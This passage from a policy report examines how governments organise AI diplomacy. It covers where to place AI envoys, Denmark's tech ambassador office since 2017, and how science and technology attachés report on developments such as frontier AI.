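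An envoy from any of these foreign ministries would therefore depend on colleagues elsewhere for the facts about a model. That would explain Verweij's round of calls in Singapore, where the foreign ministry could have answered only some of his questions.

Heijmans and colleagues scored each country on safety and auditing research, on responsibility, privacy and sovereignty, on promoting investment, and on seeking international consensus. They based the scores on desk research and on conversations with experts and national representatives. The scores don't help a ministry choose between an envoy and a division, because the study compares national strategies and the bodies that run them. The study also includes the caveat that most of the policies are so new that "any meaningful evaluation" would be premature. Most of the eight posts are also too new to evaluate properly. The Australian and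 French ambassadors have a record of several years, but much of it concerns cyber security and online platforms. Heijmans and colleagues advised the Netherlands to begin with its own interests and strengths instead of copying someone else's strategy, and a ministry designing a post could do the same.

Many governments send a technical minister to talks on AI. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, Japan's parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs met representatives of six other countries to discuss subjects including frontier AI risks. The representatives of the United Arab Emirates, Spain, Canada and the Netherlands came from ministries or portfolios for AI, digital affairs or industry. The other two, from Britain and Australia, came from foreign ministries, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Parliamentary Vice-Minister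 for Foreign Affairs ONISHI's attendance...* (2026). The source covers only one official's meetings, so it does not show who attended overall. But an envoy should expect to meet counterparts whose own departments employ engineers, and may have to brief a digital minister who speaks for the envoy's own country.

On balance, the post is better placed in the foreign ministry, provided that its holder takes part in meetings between ministries and has direct access to the head of government. Renaissance Numérique recommended much the same for France. A country about to host a summit is a reasonable exception, because it has a fixed deadline and needs someone who can call on the whole government. It should decide before the summit who will take over the work afterwards.

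### AI alone or joined to cyber

Australia combines cyber and AI under one ambassador. From 2020 to January 2025, Slovenia similarly had an ambassador who coordinated the external side of digitalisation, AI and cybersecurity. The Netherlands has kept cyber and AI apart. Ernst Noorman became its ambassador for cyber affairs in 2023, and Verweij's post is separate.

A joint post is practical because the same diplomats often attend talks on internet governance, cybersecurity and AI. Renaissance Numérique argued that a broad remit also keeps the French position coherent and consistent over time. The subjects overlap, so under the Dutch arrangement a model that can break into networks could fall to either ambassador. A broad office is also easier to adapt. Australia was able to widen its cyber post to include critical technology instead of creating a new post and waiting for other governments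 to notice it.

The main argument for separating the AI post from the cyber post is that an envoy who held both would find it easy to postpone the AI work. Cyberattacks happen every week and need a response, while a test standard for AI may matter only in two years. The two fields also require different contacts. Cyber diplomats have spent years discussing how states should behave, mainly with other governments and security agencies. An agreement on frontier AI may concern a company's model that nobody has yet used for an attack, so the envoy needs to know the developers and the people who test their models.

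The French team shows how little staff time AI can get. In June 2025 it had seven full-time equivalents: the ambassador, a deputy, three policy officers, an assistant, an apprentice and an intern. The ambassador's subjects include AI regulation, data sovereignty, digital rights, cryptocurrency rules, cybersecurity and internet governance. If the three policy officers divided these six subjects equally, AI regulation would get half of one person's time, and capability evaluations and risk thresholds would get only part of that.

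Renaissance Numérique opposed putting AI in the French title because it feared that the job would shrink to cover only AI. The government added AI to the title five months later but kept "digital", and if Chappaz's biography is right, the job still covers a wide range of subjects. The greater danger for AI safety may be that whoever holds a post with AI in its title has hardly any time for AI.

A ministry that already has a good cyber ambassador should probably add AI safety to that office, as long as at least one official there works on nothing else. If the minister can't protect that official's time, a separate envoy is worth the extra cost and the occasional disputes over who handles what.

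### One person or a division

A single envoy is quick to appoint and easy for others to find. Company staff in the San Francisco Bay Area had complained that they did not know whom to call in a government, and naming one person solves that problem. The government can also choose someone senior from outside the diplomatic service. Bouverot, for example, has a doctorate in computer science and ran the mobile operators' association GSMA, a background few career diplomats have.

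But if a single official leaves, the post can stay empty for months. France had no national coordinator for its domestic AI strategy from July 2025 until March 2026. The country's court of auditors found that nobody steered the strategy during those eight months, according to a question to the government in the Assemblée nationale. An envoy without a deputy is open to the same risk, although the French post was not a diplomatic one. At the rate Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, the best score on its index rises by about nine points in eight months. Other governments might also agree on the terms of a test while the post is empty.

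A division can keep working after its head leaves. Its staff can also cover several forums at once, which matters for South Korea's division because it has to follow the UN, the G7, the OECD and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC while working with Washington. They remember why they rejected a phrase the year before. But a division head usually ranks below several layers of officials, and so will struggle to get an urgent answer from the minister or a meeting with the chief executive of a frontier developer.

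In October 2026 South Korea's ambassador to the UN became co-chair of the UN dialogue on AI governance, as The Korea Herald reported in *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). The job called for a senior diplomat who was already close to the other delegations. But an ambassador who also has a UN mission to run can't follow frontier AI closely, so the value of the arrangement will depend on how well the division in Seoul prepares the meetings.

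South Korea has thus ended up, perhaps without planning to, with what seems the best combination, a senior envoy supported by a permanent unit. A ministry that can afford only one should start with the unit. It can borrow an ambassador for an important meeting, but a borrowed expert who has not followed the talks is of limited use. For a ministry that already has an envoy but no unit, the cheapest improvement is a deputy who sees the same papers and has authority to negotiate when the envoy is away.

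### Writing the mandate

Verweij is implementing the Dutch government's *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*, which has twelve lines of action, four each on competitiveness, sovereignty, and responsible and safe use. Parts of a few of them concern frontier AI safety. The government intends to seek a connection with an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, and to consider founding a Dutch AI security institute. It will explore with like-minded countries how to oversee powerful computing infrastructure. It also wants agreements on safe development, access, transparency and crisis response.

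These plans touch on four of the five things that governments can negotiate on AI safety: shared tests, incident reporting, access and verification. They leave out the fifth, risk thresholds. An envoy could follow the strategy for two years, working on export markets, chip partnerships and military AI, without ever discussing when a developer should hold back a model. If the ministry wants that discussion, it has to put it in the envoy's instructions. It should also decide what the envoy does when aims conflict, for example if a country objects to stricter tests but Dutch companies want to enter its market.

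The strategy is less definite about who is in charge. It makes central coordination a condition for success but lets each department keep its own responsibilities, and it does not name a coordinator. This can work while the departments agree, but during a negotiation the foreign ministry might accept an incident-reporting rule that the economic ministry thinks too costly for companies. The envoy would then need to know which of the three ministers decides. A mandate can settle this in one sentence by naming the minister who instructs the envoy after consulting the others within a fixed time.

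The mandate should also entitle the envoy's office to whatever the government's own testers know, under the same secrecy rules that bind the testers. An envoy who has to ask another ministry for test results as a courtesy will get them late, or in a version too general to use in negotiations. The mandate cannot oblige a foreign developer to share anything.

Some envoys also have other jobs. According to her Tokyo Forum profile, Bouverot chairs the board of the École normale supérieure, a leading French university, and advises companies. Jamme runs iamtheCODE, a movement that teaches coding and AI skills to women and girls. This outside work may be why a government wanted them. But before envoys see confidential test results or discuss limits on developers, the government should know who else pays them and publish which of those ties it has accepted.

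Verweij's idea of success is for the Netherlands to be a reliable partner and not to have been naïve, but it would be hard to hold anyone to that. The government will report to parliament on the strategy every two years, which is a long interval in this field. A mandate could instead require something a minister can check each year, such as a list of the draft clauses on AI safety that the envoy's office changed, with the reasons.

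The mandate should be ready on the envoy's first day. France appointed Verdier by a decree of 24 October 2018, but his mission letter, which set out his tasks, was not approved until 3 June 2019, about seven months later. That delay did limited harm in 2019, when the main subjects were online platforms and internet governance. An AI envoy who waited that long could miss a whole round of talks, and the models under discussion would have changed before the instructions arrived.

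## Denmark's tech ambassador since 2017

Denmark's tech ambassador has a longer record than most posts governments have created for AI diplomacy. The office is nine years old, has had two permanent heads and has published two strategies of its own.

### The reasoning of 2017

The Danish government wanted its foreign ministry to deal with the largest technology companies as systematically as it dealt with countries, because these companies affected Denmark as much as many countries did. Anders Samuelsen, then foreign minister, made the case in a HuffPost article, writing that some of them had market values above the GDP of most nations. The comparison overstates the companies' size, because market value is the price of a whole business while GDP is a single year's output, but few people doubted their influence. Samuelsen did not expect Denmark and the companies to agree on everything, and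 he thought disagreement was as good a reason to talk as common interests.

He promised staff and money at headquarters and abroad, and insisted that the post was not symbolic. Embassies were to feed information on new technology into Danish policy on subjects from drones to healthcare. He also had a commercial motive, as several of the world's biggest IT companies had decided to build facilities in Denmark. He wanted to make what had been an export and investment matter a priority for the whole foreign service.

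The ministry named Casper Klynge the first tech ambassador in May 2017. Samuelsen said the job was to understand international developments better and to promote Danish interests and values, as quoted in The Local's *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role* (2017). Klynge was to build direct ties with companies such as Facebook, Apple and Google, according to SBS's *Denmark ambassador for Silicon Valley* (2017).

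### Casper Klynge and the search for meetings

Klynge was a career diplomat who had served in Kosovo, Darfur and the Afghan province of Helmand. He arrived in Palo Alto in the autumn of 2017 and soon found that many companies did not want to see him. Some were "very, very difficult to get access to", he said the following summer in an interview for Mountain View Voice's *Denmark's ambassador to Silicon Valley is articulate, level-headed and done playing nice*. They were not used to dealing with an ambassador and were sceptical of him, even though he took care not to sound like a regulator. He found large differences between companies but would not name the worst. He singled out only one executive as accessible, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

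After eight months Klynge had changed his tone. At the start, he said, "we were playing nice", but by the summer of 2018 he was criticising the industry in public, following news that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. He was surprised to hear executives say that the affair had nothing to do with them. He had made some useful connections by then, but it is unclear whether the harder tone helped him make more.

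Klynge thought Denmark would have been much better placed if it had started two or three years earlier. He called the post "a foreign policy experiment", and one of his advisers, David Tarp, said it was up to the team to prove the idea worked.

Near the end of his term, Klynge and two co-authors set out the lessons in *Diplomacy in the Digital Age*, an article in the Hague Journal of Diplomacy (Klynge, Ekman and Waedegaard, 2020). They describe a "diplomatic deficit", in which new technologies develop so fast, and multinational technology companies have so much influence, that the usual structures of government and the world's diplomatic services struggle to cope. A small, open economy like Denmark's has a lot to lose from this. They propose a new kind of coalition of industry, governments and institutions to deal with the opportunities and risks of technology.

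That advice fits Klynge's experience. A country of six million people has little leverage over a company with billions of users, but several governments asking for the same thing are harder to ignore. However, practitioners wrote the article about their own project, so it is good evidence of what the office tried and why, but weaker evidence that it worked.

### Anne Marie Engtoft and the turn to democracy and regulation

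Klynge left at the beginning of 2020. The Danish embassy in Beijing introduced his successor, Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen (now Engtoft Meldgaard), on 25 August, according to ScandAsia (2020). The post had no permanent holder for more than half a year, including the first months of the pandemic.

The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark to get new tech ambassador* reported that Engtoft, at 33, became the youngest ambassador in Danish history. She came from the World Economic Forum, where she led work on how technology companies, governments and civil society could spread new technologies responsibly. Before that she was a political adviser in the Danish parliament. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's *Meet the Ambassador* lists degrees in international development and in business and politics. So neither of Denmark's two tech ambassadors was an engineer, and Engtoft was not a career diplomat.

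The foreign minister, Jeppe Kofod, wanted a new strategy, and the ministry published one in 2021. Its three themes were democracy, security and the social responsibility of large companies. Engtoft gave practical examples in a 2024 article carried by Nordot: the use of technology in elections, partnerships against gender-based violence online, and work with the US government on spyware.

The largest project was Tech for Democracy, which Denmark launched ahead of the first American Summit for Democracy in 2021. It culminated at the second summit in 2023 and produced a declaration called the Copenhagen Pledge and more than ten "action coalitions" of governments, companies and civil society groups. A follow-up, the Digital Democracy Initiative, has 300 million kroner (about €40 million) for 2023 to 2026 and mostly helps civil society groups in developing countries use technology safely.

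The office had thus taken up the coalitions that Klynge and his co-authors recommended. It also put more effort into the European Union. This probably did more than the pledge to solve Klynge's original problem, that chief executives could decline to meet a Danish ambassador, because companies that want European customers have to follow European law.

The approach worked best while the US government was sympathetic. The Danish Film Institute's *Techplomacy* (2026), an entry for a documentary about Engtoft, describes her as pushing for regulation, accountability and digital rights, and warns that the second Trump administration could wipe out all progress. Film publicity tends to exaggerate the drama, but the office does depend on who governs in Washington, since the achievements it lists include joint work with the US government on spyware.

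### The 2024 strategy

In March 2024 the ministry replaced the 2021 strategy with the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's *En ansvarlig teknologisk fremtid for Danmark og verdenen* (2024). It has four pillars, each with three priorities:

- **Engagement with the industry:** a stronger dialogue with companies on foreign policy, support for European technology, and promotion of Danish strengths abroad
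- **Rules for new technologies:** responsible global rules for AI, cooperation on quantum technology, and early knowledge of new trends
- **Security:** work with companies through the EU and NATO, cooperation with the cybersecurity industry, and more cyber diplomacy
- **Global norms and partnerships:** a stronger EU voice, digital rights and common standards, and tech diplomacy with more countries

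The ministry puts AI and quantum technology first among five technologies, ahead of biotechnology, microchips and space. It also added four fields of application: digital infrastructure, online platforms, disinformation and cybersecurity. Nine subjects are a lot for one office, even if the ministry says other departments and embassies share the work.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark published the English edition, *A Responsible Technological Future for Denmark and the World*, in May 2024. It is milder than the Danish original in places. In the Danish text, the goal is to make Europe a technological "superpower", and the tech diplomats are the government's "mouthpiece" to the industry. The English edition uses "leader" and "liaison" instead. Foreign officials who read only the translation may underestimate how much the Danish government wants to compete as well as regulate.

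The strategy does not set up an advisory council. The nearest equivalent is a forum where leading European technology companies discuss Europe's position with governments, which is more a way for the companies to be heard than a source of independent advice for the ministry. For expertise, the ministry planned to work more closely with research institutions and think tanks and to recruit more outside specialists. This is reasonable for most subjects, but a small standing group of independent researchers would have been worth adding for frontier AI, because without one the office's technical advice depends on whom it happens to have hired or met.

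### The Beijing office and the size of the team

The office began with locations in Copenhagen, Silicon Valley and Beijing. A presence in China made sense, since Samuelsen had named Alibaba alongside Google and Facebook, and Shenzhen alongside Silicon Valley. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs now lists only Copenhagen and Silicon Valley.

The ministry's published pages give neither a date nor a reason for the change, and the remaining evidence is confusing. Klynge and his co-authors listed all three offices in 2020. In August of that year, the Beijing embassy wrote that it looked forward to working with Engtoft and welcoming her to China. At some later point, the introduction to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's *Team* still named Beijing, but the list of team members covered only California and Copenhagen. Biographies copied by event organisers, such as Singapore International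 Cyber Week's *Ms Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard*, also continued to mention Beijing. By March 2024, the new strategy mentioned a representation in Silicon Valley but none in Beijing.

The Beijing presence therefore most likely faded out between late 2020 and early 2024. Pandemic travel restrictions may have contributed, as may the 2021 strategy, which criticised authoritarian governments for using technology for surveillance and censorship. The loss matters more for frontier AI than it did for social media. Denmark now has no tech diplomats stationed near the Chinese frontier developers. It still had an innovation centre in Shanghai in 2025, but innovation centres help Danish companies and researchers find partners and do not negotiate.

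Other governments often cite the Danish office as a model, but its size and cost are hard to establish because neither the 2024 strategy nor the office's current web page gives a headcount or a budget. The ministry describes the team as a mix of career diplomats, technology specialists, security professionals and policy experts. The only large sum in the strategy is 300 million kroner for the Digital Democracy Initiative, which pays for projects, not diplomats.

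In *Job Opening*, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark invited applications by 14 September 2026 for a technology adviser in Palo Alto. It offered a two-year post, with a possible extension, and asked for at least three years' experience in a field such as technology policy, security, research or the technology sector. Danish or another Scandinavian language was an advantage but not a requirement. The successful candidate had to obtain a Danish security clearance. These are sensible terms for attracting someone from Silicon Valley, although two years is a short time to build contacts.

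### Who runs the office now

Public sources differ on who holds the post. The ministry's own biography page still lists Engtoft as ambassador. IDSF's *Ditte Bjerregaard*, a conference profile, lists Bjerregaard as acting ambassador. The World Economic Forum's *Anne Marie Meldgaard* lists Engtoft as chief commercial officer of Sparrow Quantum, a Danish maker of quantum chips, but the old text below that still describes her as ambassador.

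Most of the conflict disappears once the pages are in order of date:

| When | Evidence | Who was in charge |
|---|---|---|
| By May 2025 | An OECD profile, *Ditte Bjerregaard*, gives her title as acting tech ambassador | Bjerregaard, temporarily |
| February 2026 | Another page, the World Economic Forum's *Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen*, lists her as ambassador | Engtoft |
| March 2026 | A film festival's guest page, CPH:DOX's *Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard*, does the same | Engtoft |
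| August 2026 | An organisation chart from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark names Louise Lund Henneberg as acting head of the "Techplomacy" unit | Henneberg, temporarily |

Bjerregaard, a diplomat since 2007 and previously the deputy ambassador, was probably filling in while Engtoft was away, since Engtoft had the title again the next year. Engtoft seems to have left between March and August 2026. The chart does not list Henneberg as ambassador, and V2 Security's conference biography, *Louise Lund Henneberg*, describes her as acting deputy director of the office. The September vacancy notice listed a deputy tech ambassador, Marie Dørup Olesen, as the contact for applicants' questions. On this evidence, Denmark had no permanent tech ambassador in late summer 2026, and Henneberg was running the unit.

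The exact month of Engtoft's departure remains uncertain because festival and conference pages are often out of date. The ministry could clear this up by correcting one web page. Until it does, companies and foreign governments looking up the ambassador will find someone who has probably left, which is awkward because the office is meant to be the government's point of contact.

The chart also shows that the office is now in the ministry's foreign policy branch, next to the security policy and economic security departments, while export promotion and investment have a separate branch. This structure reflects the move away from the commercial motives of 2017. The head of the unit has a political director and a state secretary between her and the minister. An ambassador with a public profile can sometimes bypass those layers, but an acting head will find it harder.

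### Where the ambassadors went

Klynge joined Microsoft in 2020 as vice-president for European government affairs, after more than two years representing Denmark to companies including Microsoft. Microsoft had by then invested a billion dollars in OpenAI. Engtoft's new employer, Sparrow Quantum, is much smaller and does not develop frontier models. Novo Holdings (2025) reported that it had raised €21.5 million in a funding round led by PensionDanmark, a pension fund, and EIFO, the Danish state's export and investment fund.

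These careers can help a ministry. Talented people may be more willing to take a government salary for a few years if the job improves their prospects afterwards. A former ambassador inside a large company knows how governments work and can tell a successor whom to call. Klynge had no one to do this for him when he started.

They also create a problem of loyalty. A tech ambassador learns which demands the government would drop under pressure and what other governments think in private, and a company would find both useful. An ambassador who hopes for a job in the industry may also avoid offending likely employers while still in post. Klynge had publicly praised Microsoft's president about a year and a half before he moved. Others might well have found Smith the most approachable executive too, and nothing suggests that Klynge favoured the company, but outsiders cannot check whether he did.

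Engtoft's move raises a milder version of the same question. The foreign ministry's quantum hub, which Bjerregaard helped set up as deputy ambassador, is responsible for promoting Danish quantum companies abroad. The Danish state has invested in Sparrow Quantum, so the company's interests overlap with the government's more than Microsoft's did.

The stakes would be higher on frontier AI safety. An ambassador who had seen confidential test results, or knew the risk threshold a government would settle for, could be very valuable to a frontier developer. A ministry should agree on a waiting period before such a person may join a company they dealt with, pay for that period if necessary, and publish a list of the ambassador's meetings with companies. A total ban on such moves would be a mistake because it would put off many of the people who understand the technology best.

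### Results and outside assessments

Nearly all the claims about what the office has achieved come from the office or its ministry. The 2024 strategy names four main results, and in each case an outsider can check that something happened more easily than that Denmark caused it:

| Result the ministry claims | What an outsider can check | What rests on the ministry's account |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark led the creation of EU digital diplomacy, with the support of all 27 member states | EU governments adopted conclusions on it in July 2022, and the EU opened an office in San Francisco | That Denmark led |
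| Danish initiative made NATO pay more attention to new technology | NATO has an accelerator programme, DIANA, with a quantum centre in Denmark | That Danish tech diplomacy paved the way |
| Tech for Democracy brought together over 200 partners | The pledge and the coalitions exist | That they made online information more credible |
| Denmark increased the exchange of information with companies on cyber threats and disinformation | Very little, as the strategy does not name the partnerships | Almost all of it |

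The table gives no reason to disbelieve the ministry, because diplomats rarely work alone and a government that persuades 26 others will find it hard to prove how much it contributed. But three of the four results are new institutions, initiatives or discussions among governments. None is a case in which a company changed a product or policy because Denmark asked it to, although the post was originally created to approach companies directly.

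Independent assessments are few and fairly favourable. Early press coverage was doubtful, and The National's *How Casper Klynge is reinventing diplomacy as the world's first tech ambassador* noted the scepticism Klynge met. The fullest recent study, *Technological diplomacy and the international positioning of small states* (2026), published in the Russian journal Baltic Region, compares Denmark with Sweden. Sweden's ambassador for cyber and digital affairs works within the foreign ministry's security department, has no offices abroad and shapes policy only together with other agencies. The study concludes that Denmark's ambassador has wider powers and better tools, and argues that one ambassador with a global mandate suits a small state because it saves the cost of placing technology staff in many missions.

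That argument about cost is plausible, but the article should be used with caution. It names the current ambassador as Mette Mølgaard, apparently a garbled version of Meldgaard. It also treats the ambassador's office as independent, but the ministry's chart shows an ordinary unit under the political director, so Denmark differs less from Sweden than the article suggests. Much of its evidence for Danish leadership comes from international rankings of digital government, which reflect public services Denmark had built over decades before it had a tech ambassador. Those services help explain why other governments listen to Denmark, but they don't show what the ambassador added.

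### What the office has done on frontier AI safety

The public record here is thin. The 2021 strategy barely mentioned AI, but the 2024 strategy has a section on it, in which the ministry promises to raise Danish priorities in international forums and with the leading AI companies. The ministry wants norms, rules and standards that address both short-term and long-term "systemic risks". These could include a frontier model helping someone break into a power grid, but the risks the section names are automation, threats to cybersecurity and people's inability to tell true from false online. The section does not mention capability evaluations or thresholds, or the first international AI safety summit, which Britain had hosted four months earlier.

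The ministry decided to recruit one AI specialist to improve its understanding of what the technology means for foreign and security policy. Quantum technology also got a specialist, along with the hub and a mandate to arrange partnerships with other countries. Denmark could build on its earlier quantum diplomacy, having signed an agreement with the United States in 2022 and helped write principles for cooperation among 13 countries. The two recent acting heads of the office, Bjerregaard and Henneberg, had both worked on the hub, Henneberg as its team leader. The ministry had good reasons to favour quantum, since Denmark has strong quantum research and no frontier AI developer, but as a result the office's deepest technical experience is in quantum technology rather than AI.

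The vacancy of September 2026 fits this pattern. The new adviser will follow online platforms and large cloud companies, focusing on online safety, AI, data centres, digital sovereignty and Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The detailed duties on AI include AI-generated content. "Online safety" here means protecting users of platforms, and the advertisement does not mention frontier models, dangerous capabilities or tests. The listed qualifications include the ability to explain technical matters clearly, but not experience of building or evaluating a model. A colleague may already cover those subjects.

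The record may also be thin for innocent reasons. Diplomats would not publish a confidential conversation with a developer about an unreleased model. The foreign ministry does not lead on AI policy in Denmark, and Denmark acts on rules for frontier developers mainly through the EU, which has far more leverage than any single member. The 2024 strategy lists a stronger EU voice on AI among the ministry's particular aims.

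After nine years of contact with technology companies, Denmark has not visibly gained knowledge of what frontier models can do. The contacts are still worth having, because its Palo Alto office is within about an hour's drive of the San Francisco headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic, and an established office can get a meeting more easily than a new one. Denmark seems to lack someone whose main job is to ask the developers about test results and who can tell whether the answers make sense.

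The ministry could change this in its next strategy, since the 2024 priorities run only until 2026, according to Nordot. It could assign one adviser in Palo Alto to work only on frontier AI, and a colleague in Copenhagen to pass the findings to the Danish officials working on EU rules. This would cost two salaries, as the office already has desk space.

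## Posting science and technology attachés to embassies

Denmark's Palo Alto office seems to lack a frontier AI specialist, who would effectively be a science attaché. Governments have posted science specialists abroad for decades, so a ministry can draw on much more experience with them than with AI envoys, although most of that experience comes from promoting research partnerships and trade.

### A month in the job

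A vacancy notice for a British adviser in New Delhi, *Science & Technology Senior Advisor* on the website Climate Change Careers, gives a fair idea of how attachés spend their time. The adviser manages workshops, visits in both directions and talks between the two governments, keeps up contacts in ministries, companies and universities, and looks for investment opportunities. The work must support British economic growth, among other aims. According to the UK government, its team in the United States also follows American science policy.

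Joint projects take up much of an attaché's time. *Mapping Switzerland's global science and innovation footprint* (Baik, 2026) describes a symposium on AI in cancer treatment and drug discovery that the Swiss embassy in Ottawa held with the University of Toronto in November 2025. About 200 people came, and Swiss start-ups presented themselves. For 2026, the embassy planned a visit by a state secretary, a day on polar research and a summit on science diplomacy.

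Attachés have to fit reporting around their other duties, and their reporting covers many fields. Gareth Davies, then head of science at the British embassy in Seoul, told Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 2016) that officers had to be generalists and usually could not go very deep into the science.

Suppose an attaché visits a university laboratory where researchers have got an open-weight model to break into a simulated company network. The attaché notes the model's version, the tools and budget, the number of attempts, and whether anyone else has repeated the result. That evening the attaché drafts a page and checks with the researchers what they are happy to share. The next day a senior colleague at the embassy adds what the host government thinks of the work. The embassy sends the page to the capital, where the AI unit asks the home government's testers whether they have seen anything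 similar. If they haven't, the result belongs in the negotiator's next brief.

This reporting can fail at several points. A generalist may be impressed by a demonstration and forget to ask how many attempts failed. The embassy may send the report to the science ministry's international office, which files it under research cooperation. Even if the report reaches the right people, they may not tell the attaché whether it was useful, so the next one is no better.

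### Three American reports

The United States has publicly reviewed its use of science attachés several times. In 1950 the physicist Lloyd Berkner wrote *Science and Foreign Relations* for the State Department. He found the department poorly equipped to deal with science, and recommended a science office in Washington and scientists in the main embassies. The department posted some scientists abroad, let the programme run down in the mid-1950s, and revived it after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

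The National Research Council's 1999 report found that the State Department's scientific expertise had declined while more of its work depended on science. The secretary of state appointed a science and technology adviser the following year. In *Diplomacy for the 21st Century* (2015), the council found that the department still needed to make science part of its ordinary work, and called for more training for diplomats and a higher rank for the adviser. The problem had changed since 1950, because the department now had scientists but too few of its other officials made use of them.

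Ten years later the department told Congress it planned to abolish the adviser's post and two technology offices and give their work to its cyber bureau, according to FedScoop. One of FedScoop's sources said most of the subject experts had lost their jobs. Cuts like these also weaken the embassies, because an attaché's report on a new model is of little use if nobody at headquarters can judge it.

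### Networks today

The best-known networks differ in size and purpose:

| Network | Staff | Posts | Who directs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Science and Technology Network | About 130 | About 65 locations | The Foreign Office and, until 2026, the science ministry |
| Swissnex (Switzerland) | Total unclear, including more than 20 science counsellors | Six main locations, plus embassies in more than 20 places | The state secretariat for education, research and innovation |
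| Innovation Centre Denmark | Unclear | Several centres, including Shanghai | The foreign and science ministries |
| China's science diplomats | More than 140 in about 2020 | 52 countries | The Ministry of Science and Technology |

Britain's Science and Innovation Network was renamed the Science and Technology Network in February 2025. The UK government's *UK’s global science and tech ambitions refreshed under new banner* attributes the change to the growing importance of technologies such as AI and quantum computing. The network did not grow after it was renamed. In April 2026 a minister still gave the number of locations as 65, according to Parallel Parliament's *Science and Technology* (2026), which means an average of two people per location. The UK government's *UK Science and Technology Network* lists the network's priorities as emerging technologies, climate and the environment, and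 global health, so AI safety is a small part of one of the three.

The network's place within the UK government is also uncertain. In July 2026 the government announced that it would break up the science ministry, which had owned the network jointly with the Foreign Office. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moves science to an enlarged trade department and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, but does not mention the attachés. Two weeks later a parliamentary committee was still asking where the ministry's teams would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026). If the attachés follow science into the trade department, they will face more pressure to do commercial work and have weaker links to the AI Security Institute's testers.

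Swissnex opened its first office in Boston in 2000, with money from the state and a Swiss bank. It now also has main offices in San Francisco, São Paulo, Shanghai, Bangalore and Osaka, according to Swissnex's *Celebrating 25 Years of Innovative Diplomacy in Boston*, and recently added science counsellors in Kenya and Poland. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Swissnex Annual Report 2025* (2026) announces a year of "intensified focus" on AI, among other subjects. In San Francisco, this meant events on applications such as robotics and digital preservation. The announcement mentions no work on dangerous capabilities.

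Denmark's innovation centres have a similar purpose. Martin Rune Hoxer, who ran the one in Shanghai, told the magazine FST Government in 2021 that he was "not a policy shaper".

### What Chinese science diplomats send home

Attachés' reports are rarely public, so outsiders can seldom study them. The exception is a bulletin in which China's Ministry of Science and Technology publishes "international technological cooperation opportunities" that its diplomats have found. For *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (2021), Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) read every one from 2015 to 2020.

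The process starts in China, where the ministry asks companies and research institutes to fill in a form on the technology they need. The form asks how advanced the technology should be, whether the other country restricts its export, and what help the applicant wants from the diplomats. Diplomats then look for matches through local contacts, Chinese professional associations abroad and events where investors meet foreign companies.

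A 2018 report from the consulate in Houston shows the result. It covers Carmell Therapeutics, a Pittsburgh company that makes materials for healing bones and wounds from human blood plasma. The report describes the product, its clinical trials and the expected date of American approval. The terms on offer were a $20 million investment and a joint venture with exclusive rights to the technology in China. This is enough information for an investor to contact the company. But the report reads like a company sales pitch, and nothing in it suggests that the diplomats checked the medical claims. A safety report that passed on a frontier developer's claims in the same way would mislead a negotiator.

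Fedasiuk and colleagues found 642 projects from 335 companies, universities, institutes and individuals in 37 countries. They sorted the projects by hand into the ten industries of Made in China 2025, a government industrial plan, plus a category for the rest.

- Russia supplied 112 projects, the United States 77, the United Kingdom 62 and Japan 57.
- Half of the 529 projects with a known type of institution came from companies and 31% from universities.
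- AI or machine learning appeared in 171 project descriptions, or 27%.
- The Houston consulate had referred 89% of the American projects. After the US government closed it in July 2020, the bulletin listed only one more.

To find out whether the reports led to anything, the researchers took a random sample of 30 companies from the 2015 and 2016 reports. Fourteen had formed a partnership with a Chinese firm or otherwise exposed their technology, and eight had not. The researchers could not tell for the other eight.

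The evidence is weaker than their claim of success suggests. One of the 14 cases is a British sensor company whose former software developer took a job in Shenzhen. Another is a South Korean company that attended a conference in Chengdu. A Chinese firm bought the Norwegian company Goodtech five days before the diplomats filed their report on it. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show how many similar companies found Chinese partners without a diplomat's help. Some of the counting is unclear too. The study gives biotechnology 190 projects and a 25% share, but 190 is nearly 30% of 642.

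The bulletin is also only a small part of the diplomats' work. The 642 projects come to about 107 a year, less than one for each of the some 140 diplomats. Their confidential reports may look quite different. The data end in 2020, before most of today's frontier developers mattered to governments.

Even so, China sends its diplomats abroad with a list of specific questions from the people who will use the answers, and this practice is worth copying for AI safety. A government's testers and negotiators could write a similar list. They might ask whether a developer has changed how it tests for hacking ability, or how long outside testers get with a model before release.

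### The cluster around San Francisco

The San Francisco Bay Area is the obvious place to ask such questions about frontier AI. It had 63 government institutions in 2023, 43 of them European and 14 from the Asia-Pacific region, according to a study by Ittelson and Rauchbauer published that year by DiploFoundation, a training and research organisation for diplomats. Few low- and middle-income countries had an office there, although Senegal, Pakistan, Guatemala and Chile were considering one.

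Many of these institutions existed mainly to help business. Ireland's consulate promoted the country as a location for companies, Australia's focused on attracting investment, and South Korea's science attaché also supported start-ups entering the American market. Others did more policy work. Switzerland's consul general was also its tech ambassador and could choose new subjects, while the embassy in Washington handled most regulatory questions. Austria ran its office jointly with its chamber of commerce and investment agency, but also organised meetings with companies about human rights.

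Company staff did not regard trade and investment as part of tech diplomacy. They complained that some diplomats came to push their government's aims instead of helping it make better-informed policy. Some companies saw governments mainly as customers.

The European Union opened an office in San Francisco in September 2022, inside the Irish consulate. Gerard de Graaf was its first head, and it reported to the EU delegation in Washington. In 2023 the office mostly explained European rules, especially the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. European rules have since become much more relevant to frontier AI, because the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers now have a legal reason to talk to European officials, which no national consulate can give them. However, a company may speak less freely to a representative of its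 regulator, and enforcement is handled by the European Commission's AI Office in Brussels rather than the San Francisco office.

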